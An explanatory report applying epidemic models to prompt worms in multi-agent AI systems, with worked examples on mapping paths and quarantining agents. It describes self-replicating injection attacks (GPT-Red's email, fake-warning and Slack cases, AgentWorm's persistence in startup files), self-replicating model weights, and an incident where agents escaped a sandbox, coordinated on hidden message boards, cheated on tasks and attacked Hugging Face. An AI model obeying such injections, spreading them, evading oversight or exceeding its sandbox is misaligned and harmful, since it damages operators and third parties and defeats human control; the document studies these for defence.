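# Quarantining compromised agents in multi-agent AI systems: what network epidemiology offers and where it fails

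## Agents, prompt worms and the epidemic models used to study them

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that divide up a job and pass one another messages, files and results. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works over several steps, using tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code editor. An attacker can exploit the links between agents with text that hijacks one agent and makes it pass the same text to its neighbours. The hijacking can then spread without further human action.

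Epidemiologists have spent about a century studying how infections move through networks of contacts and whom to isolate or vaccinate to stop them. One of their best-known findings is that protecting the hubs first, meaning the members of a network with far more links than most, can stop an outbreak with far fewer vaccinations than protecting people at random. This policy is called targeted immunisation. The counterpart for an AI agent is quarantine, in which the operator cuts the agent's incoming and outgoing paths while someone examines, cleans or replaces it. But the best-connected agent is often the one that assigns work to all the others, so the operator also needs to reroute that work through other agents or links, and the agents that take it over may become infected too. How much of the epidemiology applies to agents depends on how closely the spread of text resembles the spread of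 a germ.

An invented company, with invented numbers, will serve as an example. It runs six agents. A mail agent reads and answers outside messages, a research agent reads web pages, a coding agent writes software, a review agent checks that software, and a report agent writes summaries for the staff. The sixth, a coordinator, exchanges messages with each of the other five. The coding and review agents also write to each other directly, and all six can read and write notes in a shared folder. The company's deployment graph is a diagram with the agents as nodes and an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output can enter the second's input.

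### How received text becomes an instruction

Before each step, the software around a language model assembles one long input from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps, tool results, and any messages from other agents. Developers can label these parts and train the model to give some more authority than others. But the model still processes the whole input as text, and its developers trained it to follow instructions in text.

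Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow instructions its operator did not give. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to social engineering, in which fraudsters trick people. It traces the problem to a change since early chatbots, when a conversation involved only one user and one model. Conversations now may also include web pages, emails and documents that third parties wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI concedes the problem may never go away entirely, because language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

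A mail agent that ignored every request in its incoming mail would be safe but nearly useless, because its job includes acting on messages such as "please move the delivery to Thursday." Antipov (2026) makes a similar point in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, writing that an agent has to carry out its owner's commands and read untrusted material at the same time. He also mentions a check of 11 popular AI agents, ten of which proved vulnerable in at least some scenarios to malicious instructions placed in ordinary project files, such as the README that introduces a piece of software.

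A prompt worm is a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass it on. Suppose someone outside the company sends the mail agent a message containing one. The agent opens the message while summarising the morning's post (arrival) and treats the injected text as part of its job (adoption). It is now an infected agent, meaning one that has adopted the instructions and can pass them on. The text is in the agent's working input, and the agent may also save it somewhere more durable (storage). This could be the notes folder, which is a shared store, or the agent's own persistent state, which consists of memory, configuration and other files that it reads again after a restart. thenote.app's *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL demonstrated in August 2026 that persistent state can keep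 an infection going from one session to the next. Finally, the mail agent sends the coordinator its summary with a copy of the text inside (onward sending), and the cycle starts again at the coordinator.

The mail agent's summary may be accurate even if the agent is infected. An infected agent that passes the instructions on without behaving harmfully itself is a silent carrier, and an operator who watches only for damage will miss it.

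Every step of the cycle can fail. The infected agent may destroy the text by paraphrasing it, the neighbour may never open the file, or the neighbour may read the text and carry on with its own task. Epidemic models combine these chances into one number, the transmission probability q, which is the chance that an infected agent infects a given neighbour before someone cleans or disconnects the infected agent. If the mail agent copies the text intact four times in five, the coordinator reads the copy in time three times in four, and the coordinator adopts what it reads half the time, then q = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3. Most defences against prompt worms reduce one of those three factors.

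### From Morris II to OpenAI's disclosure

Kai Greshake and colleagues listed worms among the dangers of prompt injection in 2023. In March 2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm* presented Morris II, which it describes as the first worm designed to target connected applications built on generative AI. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II used what the paper calls adversarial self-replicating prompts, inputs that lead a model to copy them into its output and do something harmful. The worm was tested on email assistants, which it used to send spam and steal personal data. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* compared it to the 1988 worm because both exploited an overlap between data and control, in which input that a system was meant to process ended up directing the system.

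Later in 2024, in *Prompt Infection*, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari applied the idea to multi-agent systems, where agents work for the same operator and routinely read one another's output. They found such systems highly susceptible, even when the agents did not share all their messages. This matters for quarantine because it suggests that restricting which messages agents can read does not by itself stop the spread.

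Both 2024 works were laboratory demonstrations of attacks that the researchers had designed. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy described a case in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's widely used writing assistant. As Willison (2026) relates in *AI Worming through Word*, an attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material in Copilot. Copilot may follow the instructions and may also copy them into the document it is drafting. That document can then pass them to the next one, even after the attacker's original is gone. People are part of the route because someone has to choose the contaminated file as a source, so a deployment graph that shows only direct messages between agents would omit this path.

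On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". The injections came from GPT-Red, a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that they could learn to resist. OpenAI says GPT-Red works towards a goal by sending a prompt, observing how the target responds and trying again. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, the attacker in these experiments was trying both to get the target to do something harmful and to get it to repeat the injection on an output channel that others could read. The finding dates from 27 June, during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

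In the simplest attack, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange an appointment, and the email led the assistant to include the injected text in its reply, so that any AI reading the correspondence next would receive it too. A second attack, disguised as a system warning, got the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another, disguised as a saved note from the agent's own earlier session, led the agent to remove a security scan from a software build script. The most elaborate attack, on the workplace chat service Slack, was split into parts. According to Antipov, the first message pointed the agent to further data holding the next parts, which gradually drew the agent away from the user's task. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and a model of the same family had found them. The Slack attack worked on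 GPT-5.5, which had also found it, according to CBINEWS.

This is good evidence that a capable model will copy injected text into places where another agent can pick it up, and that an automated attacker can discover how to make it do so. It is weaker evidence about outbreaks, because all the tool calls were simulated, OpenAI saw no effect outside its training and evaluation environments, and, as Cross points out, the published examples show one agent reproducing the text rather than a chain of agents passing it on. The examples show that the copying step in q can happen, but they give little indication of how often it succeeds. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training objectives and expects its future models to be more robust against it. If that works, it will lower q for the new models but leave it unchanged for any older model still in service.

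### Malware that carries a model with it

The phrase "AI worm" also has a different meaning. In computer security, a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input, and several groups have recently studied worms that use a language model to break into the next machine. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes a prototype from June 2026 that ran on a freely downloadable model in an isolated virtual environment. Earlier worms followed fixed instructions, but this one could look for whatever weaknesses each new machine had.

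In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The report examined whether small models could copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, and keep running there. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on 8 of the 9 hardware types tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and at the historical rate of improvement small models would match them by the end of 2026. Such a replicator might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but be hard to stop because it would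 have no central point to switch off.

An operator would need different defenses against the two kinds of worm. Malware of the Anthropic kind infects machines through flaws in software or configuration and leaves a running program behind. Patching the flaw closes that route, and taking the machine off the network contains the copy. A prompt worm spreads over connections that the operator set up on purpose, between agents that have permission to use them, and leaves text behind in an inbox or a file. The operator has no flaw to patch in the usual sense, because the agents are designed to act on what they read.

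Not every case of agents running out of control involves a worm. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and spent about four and a half days intruding into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cross distinguishes that incident from the self-replicating injections because no untrusted text from outside had steered the agents. Epidemic models apply to things that spread by copying themselves, as prompt worms do.

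### SIR, SIS and percolation

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick laid the foundations of the standard epidemic model in 1927. Its simplest version, SIR, sorts a population into three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are permanently immune. Measles comes close to fitting this model. Infections such as gonorrhoea leave no lasting immunity, so they are described by the SIS model, in which people who recover become susceptible again.

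In both models, an outbreak can grow if the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infected member causes, is above 1. In a very large deployment where each infected agent infects 1.2 others on average, one case leads to an average of about six new cases in the tenth generation. If each infects only 0.8 others, the generations shrink on average, and the whole outbreak averages five infections, including the first. The reproduction number can mislead in a small deployment where some agents have many more neighbours than others. With q = 0.3, the invented company's coordinator infects an average of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others if all its neighbours are still healthy, while the report agent, whose only neighbour is the coordinator, infects 0.3. Whether the infection grows therefore depends on how often it reaches the coordinator.

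What happens when nodes or links disappear is the business of percolation theory, which Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley introduced in 1957 to describe fluid seeping through porous material. Percolation asks when removals break a network into small disconnected pieces. Its connection with epidemics is a neat one. Take every arrow in the deployment graph and toss a weighted coin for it once, keeping the arrow with probability q and erasing it otherwise. The agents that remain reachable from the first infected agent are the ones that an SIR outbreak would have infected by the time it ended. (This is exact if the tosses are independent. If some infected agents run for an hour and others for a week, the arrows leaving the same agent tend to survive or vanish together, and the calculation needs a correction.)

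In this example, the invented company's mail agent is infected first, q stays at 0.3, and the notes folder is left out for now. The coordinator catches the infection with probability 0.3. If it does, the research and report agents each catch it with probability 0.3, and the coding and review agents each with probability about 0.36, because they can also infect each other. The average outbreak is therefore 1.7 agents, counting the mail agent. If the infection began at the coordinator, the average would be 2.6. Removing the coordinator beforehand splits the graph into one pair and three single agents, so an infection that enters through the mail agent stops there. This illustrates the case for removing hubs, but it also leaves five agents with nobody to assign their work.

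The coin-tossing argument allows one toss per arrow because under SIR no agent catches the infection twice, but a cleaned agent usually can. Restarting an agent removes the injected text from its working input but does not change the model, so the same text can infect it again, and copies may survive in the notes folder or in a neighbour's messages. Immunity requires a further change, such as a filter that blocks the text or a model trained to resist it, and even then it may not extend to a reworded version. Without such a change, SIS is the closer description.

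SIR and SIS can predict very different numbers of infections. Suppose the only agents are the coordinator and the coding agent, which write to each other. Once infected, an agent has one chance to infect the other, which succeeds with probability q, and the operator then cleans it. Under SIR, a cleaned agent is immune, so the infection can cross at most once and the average number of infections is 1 + q. Under SIS, a cleaned agent can be infected again, so the infection can pass back and forth and the average is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q).

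| Transmission probability q | Average infections, SIR | Average infections, SIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |

The choice of model hardly matters when q is low, but when q is high, SIR understates the operator's cleaning work fivefold, even with only two agents and a single connection. In a larger network with a reproduction number above 1, an SIR outbreak runs out of agents to infect and ends, whereas an SIS outbreak can settle at a level where new infections keep pace with cleaning, and stay there for a very long time. Simple percolation, including its results about removing hubs, describes the SIR case. It can estimate how far a first wave will reach through the invented company's agents, but it cannot represent a coordinator that the operator cleans on Monday and that reads the same note again on Tuesday.

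## Mapping how one agent can infect another

A quarantine works only if the operator knows every path it has to cut. A diagram of who messages whom in the invented company would have 12 arrows, ten between the coordinator and the other five agents and two between the coding and review agents. The notes folder, which the percolation example left out, lets each of the six agents write text that any of the others can read. It adds 6 × 5 = 30 paths, 18 of which connect agents in directions missing from the diagram. If an operator cut an infected mail agent off from the coordinator but forgot the folder, the mail agent could still reach every other agent.

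### Drawing the deployment graph

Each node of the graph is a running agent, and several nodes may use the same model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent of how unsafe behaviour spreads between agents, counts each active session of an agent separately because the unsafe state is in the text the session is working from, while the model's weights stay the same. If a company runs two copies of its coding agent on two projects, the graph needs two nodes, since one copy can carry an infection while the other is clean. The graph should also include helpers that an agent starts for a few minutes and agents in a test environment, if anything they write can reach another agent.

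The next step is to find the paths between agents by going through everything that can enter each agent's input and asking who could have written it. This is safer than asking which agents are supposed to talk to each other, because that would turn up only the planned paths. The table lists six kinds of path to look for, with invented examples from the company.

| Kind of path | Example | Who can write to it | Does the text survive a restart? |
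|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The coding agent asks the review agent a question | The sender | Only if an agent saves it |
| Delegated task | The coordinator sends the report agent a brief | The coordinator | Yes, while it waits in the queue |
| Tool result | A search by the research agent returns a web page | Anyone who can edit the page | Yes, on the website |
| Shared store | The notes folder | All six agents | Yes |
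| Installed skill | Instructions for formatting code, which all six agents load | The coding agent | Yes |
| Common network | One agent's machine can read from a small server on another's | The agent running the server | Only if the server's files do |

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Skills deserve extra suspicion because agents load them in order to follow them. Tool descriptions deserve similar suspicion. Jing, Hu and colleagues point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) that with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a model often sees tool descriptions before it uses any of the tools. Anyone who can edit a description can therefore put text in front of agents that never call the tool.

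The same survey divides an agent's surroundings into five boundaries, which make a useful checklist: the agent's boundaries with its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the wider environment. Execution is the easiest to forget when mapping communication. When the coding agent saves a file or the mail agent fills in a web form, neither appears to be sending a message, but both produce text that another agent may read later.

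The operator should record the direction of each path, because reading and writing are separate permissions. If the report agent could read the notes folder but not write to it, it could still catch an infection there but not pass one on, and the folder would carry 25 paths instead of 30. The operator should record write access according to what an agent's permissions allow, which may be more than anyone intended. Wu and colleagues note that a sender the recipient recognises may itself be compromised, so knowing who wrote something does not make it safe. The last column of the table matters because text that survives a restart can connect agents that never run at the same time.

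With dozens of agents, drawing all the arrows by hand is slow and invites mistakes. The operator can instead list the places where text can sit, such as a folder, an inbox or a message channel, and note who can write to each and who can read from it. Let W(i, p) be 1 if agent i can write to place p and 0 if it cannot, and let R(p, j) be 1 if agent j can read from p. The number of separate one-step paths from agent i to agent j is then

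A(i, j) = Σ W(i, p) × R(p, j), summed over all places p.

A is the product of W and R, and the graph has an arrow from i to j wherever A(i, j) is above zero. The entry from the coding agent to the review agent is 4: their direct messages, the notes folder, the formatting skill, and the software that the coding agent hands over for checking. Blocking their direct messages closes only one of these. The diagonal entries, A(i, i), are worth keeping because they count the places where an agent can read its own earlier writing. If the text there survives a restart, the agent can reinfect itself after the operator has cleaned it.

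### Possible paths and used paths

This procedure finds the paths that text could take. Wu and colleagues distinguish these paths from actual contacts, which occur when one agent takes in something that another produced. The report agent may be able to read every note in the company's folder but open only the research agent's notes, once a week. Logs can show actual contacts if they record which agent wrote each item and which agent opened it.

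An operator needs both versions of the graph. During an outbreak, the log of used paths shows which agents have probably read the infected text, and the frequency of contact is needed to estimate how fast the infection will grow. But a quarantine has to close the possible paths, because an infected agent may start using one it never used before. Normal use can also shift. A coordinator that sends only failed jobs to the review agent will rarely use that link until many jobs start failing, and then will use it constantly. Jing and colleagues list such routing rules, along with network structure and shared memory, among the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

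Wu's team measured separately, with a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20, how often agents carry on unsafe work that another agent has begun.

Wu and colleagues propose a test for paths that logs miss because nobody thought to record them. The tester makes up a new, harmless random string, writes it somewhere with one agent's tools, and looks for it with another's. They note that separate agents may turn out to share networks, workspaces, login credentials, caches, proxies (servers that relay traffic), objects inside applications, and outside websites that agents can edit. They also recommend testing both consecutive and overlapping runs.

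The invented company could check all 30 pairs without running 30 separate tests. The operator could leave a different marker for each agent in every place that agent can write, then search everything each agent can read for the other five markers. Any marker found shows a path from the agent it was assigned to to the agent that can read it. Finding none would show only that the places and methods tried do not connect the agents, so other paths could still exist.

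### Tencent's audit of public deployments

Researchers often evaluate AI agents by running many of them in parallel, each on its own task, but the scores mean little if the agents can help one another. Wu and colleagues examined how well such setups keep agents apart in 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that work with code, command lines, browsers, desktops, phones and business software. They mostly read default settings and published launch instructions, but also ran five experiments to test whether particular paths and barriers between agents behaved as the code suggested.

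The clearest finding concerned mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. It can use Docker to run each task in its own container, a closed-off environment with separate files and programs. But its Docker setup did not give each run its own network, so the two containers the team started both joined Docker's default network. The team then ran a small service in the first container and tried to read from it in the second. The read failed before they had sent anything. After they sent three freshly generated markers, the second container read all three exactly, although the containers shared no folder and the second held no copy of the file.

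Two network settings blocked this kind of transfer. When the team switched off the second container's network, the read failed, while programs inside the container still ran. Harbor, another evaluation tool, creates a separate network for each project. In a test of this setup, the sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's request to the sender's address timed out. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, turns networking off in the container templates it generates. An agent that has to browse the web cannot work under this stricter setting. Separate networks are less restrictive, but two agents on separate networks may still be able to reach the same outside website.

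Some of the other paths did not involve the network between containers. One common way of running WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate realistic websites, gives each agent a separate browser session but lets the sessions share website accounts and the application behind them, so the next agent could see whatever one agent posts. The benchmark's scheduling rules make this less likely for agents running at the same time. The team identified this path from the source code and did not send anything over it. In SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the path was in the scoring software. Two attempts at the same task had differently named result files but used the same workspace, and the team confirmed that one attempt could overwrite the other's work there. The retail part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, isolates trials better because it builds fresh data for each one.

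The audit cannot show how common such paths are, because the team chose its cases deliberately instead of sampling at random. It also did not test whether an agent would find a path unaided, because the researchers supplied the address of the first container and used no language model. It does show that an operator can infer little about a deployment graph from the software's name. The published launch instructions for several of these tools run the agents on outside cloud services, which have their own boundaries that the team did not test.

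### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found such a path themselves, during the security evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the finer counts are estimates.

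These agents had no tool for messaging one another, but they all used the same service to install software packages. The service was not designed to stop users from communicating, and the minimal permissions for installing a package were enough to leave text that others could read. A graph of planned messages would show the 1,200 agents as unconnected points. A list of who could write to and read from each place would have shown the package service connecting all of them, with 1,200 × 1,199, or about 1.4 million, possible paths. Agents soon started using these paths, and three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there.

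When an agent's container reset, its memory went back to an earlier state, but METR notes that its messages stayed on the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry on an earlier board to 12 May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service after heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the rebuild incidentally erased that board. By 8 July the agents had a new one because the rebuilt service still let them leave text, so cleaning a shared store takes more than wiping it. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed. The people who respond to an emergency therefore need access to the map of paths.

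The main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package service, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by METR. The rest went through other parts of the service, and some agents also exchanged files through outside services. Shutting the main board would have stopped most of the traffic, but at least some agents already knew of other channels that would still have worked.

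It is unsettled how so many agents came to use the same board. In METR's account, agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, were looking for ways to cheat through the package service when they noticed traces of other agents' activity. That explains how one agent could find the board on its own, but not why so many looked in the same place. OpenAI says it believes the behaviour began when models generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. Wu and colleagues, who had only the public reports, add that agents may have learned of the board through another, unidentified channel or from something in their shared task materials. This matters for mapping because closing the package service to messages would have dealt with the main problem if the agents found the board independently, but would have left an unidentified channel open.

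Although the board was not a prompt worm, agents on it took up plans from one another's messages. OpenAI lists this behavior among the patterns that contributed to the incident. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. It is hard to say how much of that was due to persuasion, because these agents also had similar tasks and mostly ran on the same model.

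A path of infection can also run outside the deployment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a private message board. The finding comes from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the group's reconstruction of the wiki's history identified about 18,000 posts by agents that called themselves OpenAI systems. No operator can list every publicly editable website, but the map can show them all as one shared store, with an arrow into it from every agent that can post to the web and an arrow out to every agent that can browse.

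### An example with 18 agents

Six agents are too few to show how the shape of a network affects an outbreak, so suppose the invented company has grown to 18 agents. Two are routers, which divide incoming jobs among other agents and collect the results. Each router exchanges messages with the other router and with its own team of eight workers. The workers do not message each other.

Of the graph's 34 arrows, 32 run between routers and workers and two run between the routers. Each router has nine neighbours and each worker has one, so the routers are the hubs. An infection that starts at one worker has to pass through that worker's router to reach a teammate, which takes two steps, and through both routers to reach a worker on the other team, which takes three.

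In a variant of the example, the company adds a shared folder that all 16 workers can read and write but the routers cannot open. Text can now go from any worker to any other without passing through a router, which adds 16 × 15 = 240 paths. The folder cannot adopt instructions, so a worker infected by another worker's note counts as one step away from that worker.

| | Without the shared store | With the shared store |
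|---|---|---|
| Pairs of agents joined in one step, counting each direction | 34 | 274 |
| Agents that a router can reach in one step | 9 | 9 |
| Agents that a worker can reach in one step | 1 | 16 |
| Steps between workers on different teams | 3 | 1 |

The routers still have all their links, but by this count every worker is now better connected than either router. It is still best to draw the folder as a single node, with 16 arrows in and 16 out, because the operator can close it in one action.

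The workers may use far fewer than the 240 possible paths. If they open only their own teammates' notes, they use 16 × 7 = 112. The other 128 run between the teams, and the access logs would show no traffic on them. An operator who relied on the logs would conclude that an infection has to pass through both routers to spread between teams, but it could also spread directly if a worker opened a note from the other team.

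## Estimating whether an infection will grow

As in the six-agent example, the average number of infections per agent is a misleading guide to whether an outbreak will grow. In the 18-agent version of the invented company, each agent has about 1.9 neighbours on average. If an infected agent infects each neighbour with probability q = 0.4, the average agent infects 0.76 others, which suggests that an outbreak would shrink. But a router has nine neighbours and, if all of them are healthy, infects 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 of them on average. To find out whether an infection will grow, the operator has to track who infects whom, usually with the next-generation matrix, which Odo Diekmann and colleagues introduced to epidemiology in 1990.

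### Filling in the matrix

The next-generation matrix, K, is a table. The entry K(b, a) is the average number of new infections that one infected member of group a causes in group b. A group can be a single agent, or a set of agents that run the same model and have similar connections. Wu and colleagues adapt the standard formula to agents:

K(b, a) = contact rate from a to b × adoption probability ÷ removal rate of a.

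The contact rate is how often an infected agent's text enters the input of agents in group b. The adoption probability is the chance that one such contact leads the recipient to adopt the instructions. The removal rate is how quickly infected agents stop spreading the text, because they correct themselves or because someone isolates or resets them.

Suppose an infected router passes the text to each of its eight workers twice a day, and a worker adopts it one time in five. Each worker then receives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 successful transmissions a day. If the operator takes 40 hours on average to clean an infected router, the removal rate is 0.6 a day. The transmission probability q is the chance that at least one transmission to a given worker succeeds before the router is clean. If transmission and removal both happen at constant random rates, q is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. The formula gives a higher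 figure, 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 infections per worker, which would be right if every message went to a different agent from a large pool. It is too high here because the messages keep going to the same eight workers, and infecting a worker that is already infected adds nothing.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) breaks each entry into five factors: the contact rate, the time an infected agent stays active, and the chances that the text arrives, that it works on the recipient, and that it then persists. This longer version is useful because each defence reduces a different factor. Restricting messages lowers the contact rate, quarantining carriers lowers the chance of delivery, startup files that an agent cannot change make persistence less likely, and faster detection shortens the active time.

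The 18-agent graph would need an 18 × 18 matrix, but the two routers are interchangeable and so are the 16 workers, so two groups are enough. With q = 0.4 on every link, the entries are:

| Average new infections among | Caused by one infected router | Caused by one infected worker |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Workers | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 0 |

### Why the threshold is 1

Multiplying the matrix by the current numbers of infected routers and workers gives the expected numbers in the next generation, as long as most agents are healthy. Starting from one infected router, the expected totals in successive generations are 1, 3.6, 2.7, 5.7, 5.8 and 9.6. They rise unevenly because much of the infection passes back and forth between routers and workers, but over many generations the growth factor approaches a constant.

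We can find that factor, g, by looking for a mixture of R infected routers and W infected workers that keeps its proportions from one generation to the next. From the table, gR = 0.4R + 0.4W and gW = 3.2R. Substituting the second equation into the first gives g² = 0.4g + 1.28, so g is about 1.35. This is the matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. After many generations, the expected numbers change like powers of g, so they grow if g is above 1 and shrink toward zero if it is below 1.

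When every link has the same q, the growth factor is q times the spectral radius of the graph, with each arrow counted as 1. The spectral radius here is 3.37, so the growth factor is 3.37 × 0.4 = 1.35. The infection stops growing only if q falls below 1 ÷ 3.37, or about 0.30. In the example with two messages a day, the operator could lower q that far by cutting the average cleaning time from 40 hours to about 25.

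The shared folder raises the estimated growth factor considerably. If an infected worker's notes there infect each of the other 15 workers with probability 0.1, the zero in the table becomes 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the growth factor rises from 1.35 to 2.21. Each path through the folder is only a quarter as infectious as a direct link, but the folder creates 240 such paths.

Below the threshold, the matrix also gives the expected size of the whole outbreak. Adding up all the generations gives (I − K)⁻¹ multiplied by the initial infections, where I is the identity matrix. Above the threshold the sum is infinite, but an infection can still die out. If the company's first infected agent is a worker, the infection has a 60% chance of ending there, because the worker can spread it only through its router.

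### Two groups that sustain each other

An operator who tests each team of agents separately can miss an infection that grows by passing between teams. Matsuoka, of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, works through such a case in the same paper. The paper is named for "Order 66", the command in *Star Wars* that turns a trusted army against its commanders, and its main scenario concerns agents that carry a dormant instruction until something activates it. Its model of spread also applies to ordinary prompt worms.

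The example has a group of networked agents that can write messages and shared files, and a group of more isolated agents that still use some of the first group's output. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Average new infections among | Caused by one networked agent | Caused by one isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Networked agents | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Isolated agents | 0.40 | 0.45 |

(Matsuoka puts the source of infection in the rows instead of the columns. Swapping them does not affect the spectral radius.)

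Within each group, an infected agent causes fewer than one new infection, so the infection would die out in either group alone. Together the groups have a spectral radius of 1.092, so it grows. One infected networked agent leads to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 infections in its own group, counting itself. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which lead to about 2.9 infections in the isolated group, counting the first 1.6. These infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents, so one round trip between the groups turns one infected networked agent into 1.6.

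Matsuoka turns this into a general test. If a and d are the entries within the two groups, both below 1, and b and c are the entries between them, the infection grows when b × c is greater than (1 − a) × (1 − d). Here 0.22 exceeds 0.1375, so the infection grows. Changing one entry might be enough to stop it. Reducing the return path from isolated to networked agents from 0.55 to below 0.34 would bring the pair under the threshold.

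Matsuoka's controlled version goes much further, lowering the within-group entries to 0.35 and 0.12 and the other two to 0.08 and 0.10, which brings the spectral radius to 0.381. Because all four entries change at once, we can't tell from this version which control matters most.

### How far to trust the threshold in a small deployment

The matrix assumes that infected agents never run out of healthy neighbours. This is reasonable at the start of an epidemic in a country of millions, but it fails almost immediately in the 18-agent company. With q = 0.4, one infected router infects 3.2 workers on average, and in the matrix these workers pass 3.2 × 0.4 = 1.28 infections back to the router. But several workers reinfecting the same router still produce only one infected router. Once the operator has cleaned it, the chance that at least one of its workers reinfects it is 1 − (1 − 0.4²)⁸, or 75%.

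The graph is simple enough that we can calculate the average outbreak size. The table assumes that the infection starts at a router and that the operator cleans each infected agent after it has had one independent chance to infect each neighbour. The SIS column counts each reinfection as a new infection.

| q | Growth factor from the matrix | Average infections, SIR | Average infections, SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
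| 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 1.35 | 5.9 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 7.5 | 550 |

The average outbreak size increases without a sudden jump as q passes the threshold of 0.30. Under SIR, the increase is steady, with no visible change at the threshold, because the routers and workers form a tree, with no loop through which the infection could reach new agents indefinitely. Under SIS, the number of infections climbs steeply around the threshold but stays finite, because eventually every transmission in a generation fails and the infection dies out. The formula for the outbreak's total size is unreliable near the threshold. At q = 0.29, it gives 89 infections, but the exact SIS average for this graph is 12.

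The growth factor is still useful for comparing designs, and it gives early warning of the SIS case, in which the operator cleans the same 18 agents repeatedly. A simulation is better for estimating the size and duration of an outbreak. The operator gives each arrow its own transmission probability, starts an infection at a plausible entry point, and draws random numbers to decide which agents infect which others, which get cleaned, and when. Repeating this a few thousand times shows the range of outcomes as well as the average.

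The range matters because agents tend to fail together. Wu and colleagues list shared causes of failure, limited capacity and repeated contacts among the things that can shift the threshold. Suppose that all 18 agents run the same model, and that a given injected text either works on that model with q = 0.8 or does not work at all. If the two cases are equally likely, the average q is still 0.4, but half of all infections now end at the first agent and the other half reach an average of 13 of the 18 agents under SIR. Looking only at a growth factor of 1.35 would not prepare an operator for either outcome.

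### What AgentWorm measured

The hardest number to obtain is q. The most direct evidence comes from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team built a prompt worm for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. The worm gets an agent to write the injected text into a configuration file that the agent reads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent passes the text to other agents it meets in shared message channels. They ran all their tests on isolated private networks.

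The main experiment tested five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful task, with 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250. An agent could receive the text from a web page, from a skill package that another agent recommended, or in a message that the infected agent had to retype. A trial counted as successful only if the agent saved the text, ran the harmful task after a restart, and then passed the text on during a routine exchange. With up to three attempts per target, 63% of trials succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Skill packages worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for retyped messages and 51% for web pages.

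This definition of success is too strict for estimating spread because it counts silent carriers as failures. Kimi-K2.5 passed on the text in 55% of trials, though its success rate was 40%. The five models passed it on in 55% to 95% of trials.

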